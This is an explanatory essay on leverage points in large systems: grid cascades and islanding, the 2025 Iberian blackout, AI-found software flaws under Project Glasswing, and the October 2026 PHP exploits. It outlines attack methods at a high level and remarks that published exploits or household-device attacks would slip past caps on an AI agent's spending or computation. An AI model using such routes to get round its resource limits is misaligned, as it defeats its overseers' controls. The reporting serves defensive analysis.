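When a line fails, its power immediately flows along the remaining lines, in proportions set by the physics of the network, not by anyone's choice. If another line now carries too much, it heats up and sags, and a relay disconnects it. Its power then moves to other lines.

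Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. Because the rule covers the worst single fault rather than the average one, it comes closer than most defences to limiting worst-case gain. But it doesn't cover several faults together. Spain's grid passed its N-1 checks on the morning of the 2025 blackout, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

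All the generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe. If customers use more power than the power stations supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning generators, which slows them and lowers the frequency. At around 47.5 Hz, power stations begin to disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Since the whole grid shares one frequency, a shortage in one country affects all the others connected to it.

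Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing any work. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, explains that capacitors produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and inductors absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Most customers' equipment absorbs reactive power. A transmission line absorbs it when carrying a lot of current and produces it when carrying little. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so each region needs its own means of controlling voltage.

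The main automatic defence against a supply shortage is *load shedding*, a small, deliberate blackout that disconnects some customers to keep supply and demand in balance. Relays in local substations monitor the grid's frequency and disconnect one block of customers after another as the frequency falls, starting at 49 Hz in continental Europe. Load shedding works only if disconnecting those customers helps the grid.

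### Choosing where and when to cut

If load shedding can't keep a grid intact, splitting it may keep some parts running. Relays often split a grid by accident, at whichever lines they open. Controlled islanding is an attempt to split it along a better boundary.

The algorithm first groups the generators that swing together. After a disturbance, generators speed up and slow down slightly relative to one another. Strongly linked generators move together, and each group swings against the others like weights joined by a spring. An island that contains two groups swinging apart is likely to break up again, so the algorithm keeps each group whole and puts the boundary between groups.

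The algorithm then chooses which lines to cut. It treats the grid as a network of substations joined by lines, and looks for a set of lines whose removal separates the groups and leaves each island's supply close to its demand. Even 100 substations can be divided between two islands in about 10³⁰ ways, which is too many to check, so practical methods find a good cut, though not necessarily the best one, in seconds or less.

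Many of these methods minimise the total power flowing on the lines they cut, instead of the imbalance in each island. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a region imports 1,000 megawatts from the north and exports the same amount to the south. Cutting it off leaves its supply and demand balanced, but its northern customers now need the power that used to go south, and the lines inside the region may not be able to carry it to them.

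Timing the split is probably the hardest part. Cutting too early may black out customers over a disturbance that would have faded by itself, while cutting too late is useless because the generators have already fallen out of step and relays are opening lines at random. Controllers track the angle between the groups of generators, which is how far one group has turned ahead of the other, and act when that angle and its rate of change suggest that the groups won't get back in step. The owner of a vulnerable website faces a slower version of this problem when deciding whether to take it offline.

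Finally, each island has to balance itself. How long it has depends on the energy, E, stored in its spinning generators. That energy is proportional to the square of their speed, so a 1% loss of speed releases about 2% of it. Setting the power drawn from the generators equal to the shortage gives

**rate of change of frequency = f₀ × (supply − demand) / (2 × E)**

where f₀ is the normal frequency.

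Suppose an island has 1,000 MW of demand and 700 MW of supply, and its generators have a combined rating of 750 MW and store five seconds' worth of output at that rating (3,750 megawatt-seconds). The frequency changes by 50 × (−300) / (2 × 3,750), or −2 Hz per second. It reaches 49 Hz in half a second and, without intervention, 47.5 Hz in 1.25 seconds. Now suppose relays disconnect 100 MW of demand at each of three frequencies.

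| Time | Frequency | Demand disconnected so far | Remaining shortage | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.0 Hz | 0 | 300 MW | 2.0 Hz per second |
| 0.50 s | 49.0 Hz | 100 MW | 200 MW | 1.3 Hz per second |
| 0.65 s | 48.8 Hz | 200 MW | 100 MW | 0.7 Hz per second |
| 0.95 s | 48.6 Hz | 300 MW | 0 | 0 |

The frequency stops falling after less than a second, and power stations can then raise their output to bring it back to 50 Hz. The table assumes relays act instantly. When the frequency is falling at 2 Hz per second, a 0.1-second delay lets it fall another 0.2 Hz before the relays disconnect the first customers.

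A better boundary would reduce the damage. If the island could include one more power station with 200 MW of output, the shortage would fall to 100 MW and customers using 200 MW would keep their power. That helps overall only if the neighbouring island has power to spare. An island with too much supply must disconnect generators before its frequency gets too high.

Stored energy matters as much as the boundary, since halving E doubles the rate of fall. *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, projects that stored energy in Europe's grids will decline steadily until 2040. Wind and solar plants generally connect through electronics and don't contribute spinning mass as older power stations do. Future islands will therefore have less time to balance themselves, unless batteries or other fast equipment compensate.

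### How Europe's grid split in 2006 and 2021

On 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines overloaded and disconnected one after another. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, which then coordinated the continental grid, describes how the grid broke into three islands. The western island was badly short of power, and its frequency fell so far that more than 15 million households lost their supply. Reserves and load shedding brought the frequency back to normal there and in the south-eastern island, which was also short of power.

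A smaller split followed on 8 January 2021. It began with a malfunction at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Breakdown of Continental Europe synchronous area started in Croatia* (2021), and divided the continent's grid in two from 14:05 to 15:08. The frequency in the north-western part fell to 49.74 Hz within about 15 seconds, according to the Polish grid operator's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (PSE, 2021). That is well above the 49 Hz at which load shedding starts. ENTSO-E (2021) found no major effect on consumers and credited quick coordination between operators. CEENERGYNEWS reported that operators handled the split better than in 2006, partly because of the lessons and EU rules that came out of the earlier event.

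In July of the same year, the Spanish and Portuguese grids separated from the rest of the continental grid for about an hour. *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), published by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, found that some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage.

In all three cases relays opened the lines, and no algorithm chose the boundary. These events are therefore good evidence that islands can survive with enough reserves and load shedding, but they provide little evidence about controlled islanding, which has been studied mostly in simulations. In 2006 a well-chosen boundary might have left the western island with a smaller shortage, though nobody can know whether a controller would have found it in time.

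### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The 2025 blackout affected about 55 million people and was the largest in Europe since Italy's in 2003. Bialek (2026) reports in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, generated about 70% of Spain's electricity that day. Only ten conventional power stations were adjusting their reactive power to control voltage, fewer than usual, and few of them were near the wind and solar plants.

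Power flows began to oscillate at 12:03, half an hour before the blackout. Bialek attributes this first oscillation to faulty controls at a solar plant. In another, from 12:19, Iberia swung against eastern Europe. Operators followed an agreed procedure by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports to France. This calmed the oscillations, but it left each line carrying less power, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports eleven reconnected lines and Bialek reports ten, but both conclude that the reconnections worsened the overvoltage.

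The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. Reconnecting a reactor in Spain required a decision and a manual command. By 12:32, about 58% of the total reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides presenting the official findings.

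Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large plants cut their output by about 500 MW in under a minute, they also absorbed less reactive power, by about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025). This raised the voltage, and relays began to disconnect generators.

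| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
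| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Each disconnection made the next more likely, which Bialek calls a vicious circle. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power when they disconnected, so the voltage rose for the plants still connected. The lines then carried less power and so absorbed less reactive power too, which raised the voltage further.

Some of the relays acted too early. The relay at the Granada transformer was measuring voltage on the plants' side. On the transmission side, the voltage was 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's limit of 435 and even the 420 that most of Europe uses. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the applicable rules. Correct settings would have kept plants running and absorbing reactive power for longer, though the settings themselves wouldn't have lowered the voltage.

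### Why load shedding failed and separation worked

Load shedding, a remedy for a shortage of supply, worked as its designers intended. The frequency in Iberia fell to 48 Hz by 12:33:21, low enough to trigger most of its stages, according to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. But the problem was excessive voltage. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage further, and more generators disconnected. ENTSO-E attributes the failure of load shedding to the "overvoltage nature" of the event.

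Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives another reason why load shedding may help less than its designers expect. A district with many rooftop solar panels also generates power, so disconnecting it removes supply as well as demand. If the panels are producing more than the residents use, disconnecting the district could worsen the shortage.

More inertia from spinning mass wouldn't have prevented the blackout either. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the final report's finding that Iberia would still have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values". Albustami and Taha cite the report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage in that time.

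Disconnecting Iberia protected the rest of the European grid. The lines to France opened automatically once Iberia fell out of step, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe, apart from a brief disruption just across the French border. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a German news report, counts this among the things that went well.

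Portugal was on the side of the split that blacked out. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records no disconnections in Portugal until 12:33:18, by which time Spain had lost 2,500 MW. A cut along the Portuguese border a few seconds earlier might have saved Portugal. Portugal would have lost the power it was importing from Spain, but load shedding is meant for such shortages. Nothing would have triggered the relays to cut there, since Portugal and Spain apparently stayed in step with each other while both fell out of step with France.

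The three disconnections removed 2,010 MW of generation. According to Digital Substation, Spain then lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the power that customers in both countries were using. The final loss was about 16 times the initial loss of generation, or about 13 times if smaller plants are included, which brings the initial loss to 2,500 MW. The amount of generation lost was a poor guide to the danger. Europe's operators keep enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so this loss should have been manageable if it had been only a shortage of supply.

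A monitoring rule missed the overvoltage in a similar way. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, notes that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for grid incidents counts a high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down two countries didn't qualify. (The blackout itself received the highest rating, of course.)

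Who was to blame is still in dispute. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed generators that disconnected when they shouldn't have and power stations that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. ENTSO-E's panel found many interacting causes and left liability to the authorities. According to Bialek, Spain's competition regulator opened an investigation into Red Eléctrica and the power companies in April 2026. UKERC says the operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from wind and solar plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

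Most of the recommendations are straightforward: let wind and solar plants control voltage, which Spain has begun to do, automate the reactors, narrow Spain's permitted voltage range, and check relay settings. Albustami and Taha propose a program that looks for trouble in advance. For each possible event, such as a plant disconnecting or an operator connecting a line, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay, predicts which relays will act next, and looks for the cheapest fast correction. On a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within seconds. The program searches for leverage points, but it depends on operators knowing the relay settings, and many of those in Spain were wrong or unknown.

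Blackouts caused by overvoltage may also be less unusual than they looked in 2025. ENTSO-E called the Iberian blackout the first of its kind, but in April 2026 Balkan Green Energy News reported that an ENTSO-E panel had found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia too.

### Attacks through household devices

Someone who gained control of many internet-connected appliances could switch them all on or off at once and upset the balance between electricity supply and demand. In 2018 Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated such attacks on models of real grids. Hulme (2018) reports in *Researchers Find Power Grid, IoT Device Security a Dangerous Mix* that the effects ranged from local outages to large-scale blackouts.

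A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a large North American grid, including how its protective equipment would react, and found that the existing protections contained most of the damage. Load shedding or a split left some customers without power, but the rest of the system survived.

The later study is more convincing because it includes defences that real grids have. But it assumes that those defences work as modelled, and the Iberian relays are a reason to be careful about that assumption. Neither study tests a real attack. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, a subsequent paper by Soltan and colleagues, presents methods for setting generators' output in advance so that no line overloads immediately after an attack, or for checking that operators could clear any overload quickly. Running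 generators this way probably costs more than using the cheapest ones first.

The devices' owners would pay for the electricity, so such an attack would barely count toward a cap on an AI agent's spending. Load shedding and relays respond to changes in frequency or voltage, regardless of who caused the change or how much they spent.

### When preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely

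Defences that stop small failures can have an unwelcome effect. *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson, 2003) studies this effect using a model with two timescales. On each simulated day, demand varies at random and some lines fail, which may cause other lines to overload and fail in a cascade. Over simulated years, demand grows and engineers add capacity to the lines that failed in blackouts.

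The researchers then assumed that operators could handle any overload affecting fewer than a certain number of lines. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent.

This happens because engineers in the model strengthen the grid in response to blackouts. With fewer small blackouts, they strengthen it less often while demand keeps growing, so more lines run close to their limits. When an overload exceeds what the operators can handle, it spreads through a grid with little spare capacity. In terms of the cascade model, the defence prevents many short chains of failures but lets k, the number of further failures each failure causes, gradually rise.

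A hypothetical example shows why this matters for bounding impact. Suppose a grid has ten small blackouts a year that cost $1 million each, and one large blackout every ten years that costs $100 million. The average cost is $20 million a year. A defence that prevents nine of the ten small blackouts but doubles the frequency of large ones would raise the average to $21 million a year. It would still look like a great success in most years, because most years would have no large blackout.

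Blackout data support parts of this account. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) examined 15 years of North American records and found that large blackouts were much more common than a bell curve would predict, which matches the model. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. Neither result shows that preventing small blackouts caused large ones. Storms vary enormously in size, and that alone could produce a similar pattern. Engineers also strengthen lines when a study predicts trouble, without waiting for a blackout, which weakens the link between blackouts and upgrades that the model depends on. A proper test would compare similar grids that differed only in how they handled small failures, but no such grids are available.

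The mechanism is still plausible enough that defenders should take precautions. The danger comes from hiding small failures without fixing their causes, so one precaution is to treat harmless failures as seriously as harmful ones. According to Power Magazine, ENTSO-E's panel makes a similar recommendation, that operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation to find faulty relay settings before those settings contribute to a blackout.

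### What less-connected grids lose

Although splitting a grid can protect the neighbours, countries have historically connected their grids to share reserves and keep frequency steadier, according to EPRG. Suppose ten regions each have a largest power station of 1,000 MW. If the regions are separate, each needs 1,000 MW in reserve to cover the loss of that station, or 10,000 MW in all. If they are connected, they could keep 3,000 MW and still survive three such failures at once, provided the lines between them can carry the power. A larger grid also has more spinning machines, whose stored energy slows changes in frequency. The 300 MW shortage that lowered the small island's frequency by 2 Hz per second would lower it by only 0.02 Hz per second in a grid with a hundred times the stored energy.

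The main Texas grid has only small links to its neighbours, which protects it from failures elsewhere but limits how much power it can import in an emergency. During the freeze of February 2021, when many power stations and gas supplies failed, it could import very little, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. The grids to its north and east were also short of power, but they imported far more and disconnected far fewer customers.

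Connections also help after a blackout. Red Eléctrica calls its links to other countries crucial to the recovery from the 2025 blackout and wants more of them. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the links' capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun. Both may be right, because restarting a grid requires a live supply, but beyond a certain point extra capacity adds little.

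Direct-current links are a partial compromise. They carry power between grids that don't run in step, so a fall in frequency on one side doesn't automatically pass to the other. But the flow through a link depends on how its controls are set. On 28 April 2025 the direct-current link between Spain and France was set to a fixed flow, and it kept exporting Spanish power for three seconds after the other lines had opened.

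Splitting the grid only in an emergency keeps most of the benefits of a large grid, provided the islands can run alone. Power Magazine reports that in Spain, attempts to restart the grid locally failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. Some generators that should have started without outside power didn't, and wind and solar output that operators couldn't control made small islands unstable. ENTSO-E's panel recommends that operators test restarts and island operation every three years under realistic conditions.

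## Finding and patching flaws in widely used software

A wrong relay setting in Spain affected one power plant or a small group of them, but a mistake in shared software is present on every computer that runs it. Owners often don't know they are running it, because programmers build new programs largely from existing components. One such component, wolfSSL, handles encrypted connections on billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The developers have since fixed it.

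Such a flaw is a leverage point because an attacker has to do the expensive work only once. Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 finding a flaw and writing an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Each attempt then costs a tenth of a cent, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each break-in does $1,000 of harm. If a thousand servers run the component, the total harm is about $10,000, or 20 cents per dollar spent. If a million servers run it, the harm is $10 million for about $51,000, or nearly $200 per dollar spent. If someone publishes the exploit, the next attacker saves the $50,000, and the harm rises to $10,000 per dollar spent. A cap on an agent's computation might stop it from finding the flaw, but would do little to stop it from using a published exploit.

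Fixes have some of the same leverage, since one fix can serve everyone. But a fix protects a server only after somebody installs it there.

### From discovery to installation

Most of the industry follows a procedure called coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret until a fix is ready. A person who finds a possible flaw checks that it is real, usually by reproducing it and working out what an attacker could do with it. They then report it privately to the people who maintain the component, who are often volunteers. The maintainers confirm the problem, write a fix (a *patch*) and test that it doesn't break other programs.

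By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to update. Flaws also receive a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue, so everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to.

Many users get a component from a company that packages it with other software. Maintainers may send these companies the patch early, under an embargo, so that they can all release it at the same time. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, from the internet security company Akamai, describes the labels used to show each recipient who else may know. The arrangement has no legal force, so it depends on everyone knowing the terms and keeping to them. According to the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the private reporting system on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, has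 no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the finder have to agree on one separately.

Releasing the patch reveals the flaw before everyone has installed the fix, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Operators then have to install the patch quickly, but they also have to test it on their own systems and perhaps restart services that customers are using.

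AI has made the first step, discovery, much faster. The other steps still depend mostly on people.

### How far Project Glasswing's findings got

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers had models as capable as Mythos Preview. About 50 partner organisations received early access to the model and used it on their own code. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks what happened to the flaws found in those projects.

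| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the confirmation rate may not be the same for the other 31,590 candidates.

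Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so the reported findings in the table are not simply a subset of the confirmed ones. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had led to a report. Some of the others duplicated known bugs, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting to be reported because it and the firms lack the capacity.

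Maintainers' queue of unpatched flaws has grown. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the figures for 22 May to a security mailing list. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws, about 21 a day, while maintainers patched another 532, just over three a day. The backlog nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but at the same rate maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws.

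These rates are approximate. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview's findings, while the November figures include those of other Claude models. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company stopped counting many reports in November because they duplicated its other findings, so the true rate was probably higher than 21 reports a day. The patch count is probably also too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the fix itself.

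Part of the backlog also exists because patches take time and many of the reports are recent, but this can't explain all of it. By 2 November, all 1,596 reports from before 22 May were more than five months old, well past the 90-day window. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no recorded fix, or somewhat fewer if Anthropic later removed some as duplicates.

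More likely, maintainers are overloaded. Anthropic said in May that several were short of capacity and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also said that a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch, but this average presumably leaves out bugs that nobody has patched yet.

### Do the figures hold up?

The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed only 202. Another 247 ledger entries were withdrawn or duplicates. In 18 cases the maintainers had already patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

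Garrity also found that Claude rated flaws as more serious than maintainers did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Anthropic's figures from May are consistent with this. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with the rating for 62.4%.

The mismatched totals suggest that the dashboard is approximate, but the difference in severity matters more. A backlog of 4,458 reports is less alarming if many of them concern minor flaws, though maintainers then spend scarce time on reports that turn out not to be urgent. Garrity cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where only one of five reported findings was a confirmed vulnerability. He still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. His figure of 421 provides a useful midpoint. Patches arrived at about three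 a day both before and after late August, so the growing backlog doesn't seem to have sped up the fixing.

Organisations that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. That is over two-fifths as many patches as 680 open-source projects produced together. Business customers using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison is loose, because a company can choose which flaws to work on first and Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 were.

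### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run the programming language PHP on their servers. In 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in years, a developer found early signs of a problem in how PHP handles running out of memory. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that, according to the PHP Foundation, the security team considered several fixes, worried about releasing a wrong one, and repeatedly put the work aside for other duties. The foundation, which funds PHP's developers, called this a "structural failure". The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

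When PHP runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and runs a clean-up routine. If it was still building a piece of data, the routine treats the unfinished data as complete. An attacker can exploit this with a carefully written request to make the server run commands. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes a second flaw, in which data from one request remains after PHP has released the memory that held it, and a later request may use it. Both are memory errors, which some programming languages largely prevent.

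In August 2026, during an audit that OpenAI paid for, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to turn the old problem into a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. If several defenders could find the flaw within two weeks, attackers probably could too. The PHP team made the fix its top priority from 11 August and planned to release it on 22 October.

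The secret lasted until two days before the release. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大な脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the foundation's timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP brings the release forward to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working |
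| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that packages PHP, releases software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

A self-employed consultant who was among the first to post the numbers later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026), he said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that someone else had told her the same. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of letting attackers study the fix for six hours while other users waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several other researchers first and had released the fix to the public, not just to his customers.

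Governments acted before seeing whether attacks would follow. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to patch vulnerable systems immediately or disconnect them. According to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026), government sites in Australia, Finland and the Netherlands were among those that went dark. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its own guidance, although its alert said it was not aware of any active exploitation (Information Age, 2026). Taking a site offline is the simplest form of separation, and it has the same timing problem as splitting a grid.

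### Attempts and confirmed break-ins

Amazon's decoy servers, which attract attackers so that it can study them, recorded attempts to use the PHP flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, and the attacker's tools apparently couldn't have worked. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the patch announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of disclosure. The total later reached the millions.

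An attempt is only a request that might break in. On 21 October the PHP Foundation said it had seen no working exploit. However, the Hindustan Times reports that researchers at the security company Tolmo built one in under 24 hours with AI's help. Before the current models, they had expected such work to take several weeks.

The first solid evidence that the attack worked came on 24 October, from three decoys run by Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes how the attackers made PHP run out of memory, retrieved about 800 kilobytes of internal data, and used it to locate a particular function in memory. They then sent another request that ran a command. They did this 35 times. Karimi had configured the decoys to make attacks easier, so the result shows that the method works, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. Two days later, the US Cybersecurity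 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added both flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit.

Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (2026) describes a report by the security firm Dream on attackers who scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that looked vulnerable, and broke into 24 of them and one management server. They combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, and the whole sequence took less than 15 minutes. They got in through a management page that Dream thinks should never have been reachable from the internet. Patching either the PHP flaws or the Linux flaw, or closing off that page, would have stopped this sequence.

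Palo Alto Networks' research team also said that attackers had used the flaws to breach a European government, but withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how they had got in.

By mid-November, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had overestimated the threat. An attack works only if the attacker knows how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to learn from outside without crashing it. But some break-ins may still be undiscovered. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly points out that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later.

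Patching explains little of the low number of break-ins. About a week after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys found 32.5 million PHP services still running a vulnerable version and 11.2 million running a fixed one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Updates had surged for two days and then dropped off. Most of the servers ran PHP 7.4, which received its last update four years ago, so their owners had no official patch to install. These counts are unreliable, because another 60 million services don't show their version and some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number. Still, the difficulty of the attack seems to have protected many more servers than the patch did. The owners with the most to lose may also have been the quickest to update.

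On 19 November PHP released another security update. One version alone fixed 18 numbered flaws, some as dangerous as October's, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* (2026). The main weakness of patching as a way to bound an agent's impact is that the next-worst flaw remains after each fix, and nobody knows how many are left. Each fix still helps somewhat by making an attacker's search longer.

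### When an update causes the failure

An update system that can reach millions of computers in minutes is itself a leverage point. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its attack-detection software. *What we know 4 days after a software update* (Sottile, 2024) reports that it disabled an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Delta Air Lines and its regional partners cancelled more than 3,500 flights by the end of the next day, and one economist thought the total cost could exceed $1 billion. CrowdStrike soon corrected the update, but some customers had to repair their machines themselves.

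Unlike CrowdStrike, Cloudflare was rushing to fix a newly discovered flaw when it caused an outage on 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company changed a security setting in hundreds of cities at once to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. For about 25 minutes, its network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, so that a fault would show up in a few places first, and it decided to do the same for changes to settings.

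Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a faulty one but leaves most computers vulnerable for longer. Suppose a company has a million computers, one update in a thousand is faulty, and a faulty update costs $100 for each computer it reaches. Updating them all at once has an expected cost of $100,000. Updating 1% of them first and waiting a day reduces that to $1,000, if a day is long enough for the fault to show. But the other 990,000 computers are unprotected that day, and if each break-in costs $1,000, waiting saves money only if attackers would break into fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. Confirmed PHP break-ins have been far rarer than that. Many operators could therefore probably have spent a day testing the fix, but they had no way to know this on 21 October.

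### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had outages within a week in November 2026. Many people suspected that rushed patches had caused them, but the operators gave other explanations.

| Organisation | Date | Operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | A hidden Windows defect, a surge of traffic and gateway servers that were offline |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A router replacement that overloaded the network |
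| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug affecting data-centre hardware |
| NSA | 17 November | Problems during scheduled routine maintenance |

Microsoft's email and Teams services were down for about 24 hours. According to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), a surge came when Teams switched to backup systems, much as power from a failed line can overload the remaining lines. The FAA's failure led to the longest nationwide halt to US flights since September 2001. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) puts the cancellations at about 12,500 that day, while *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, gives a total of more than 18,000.

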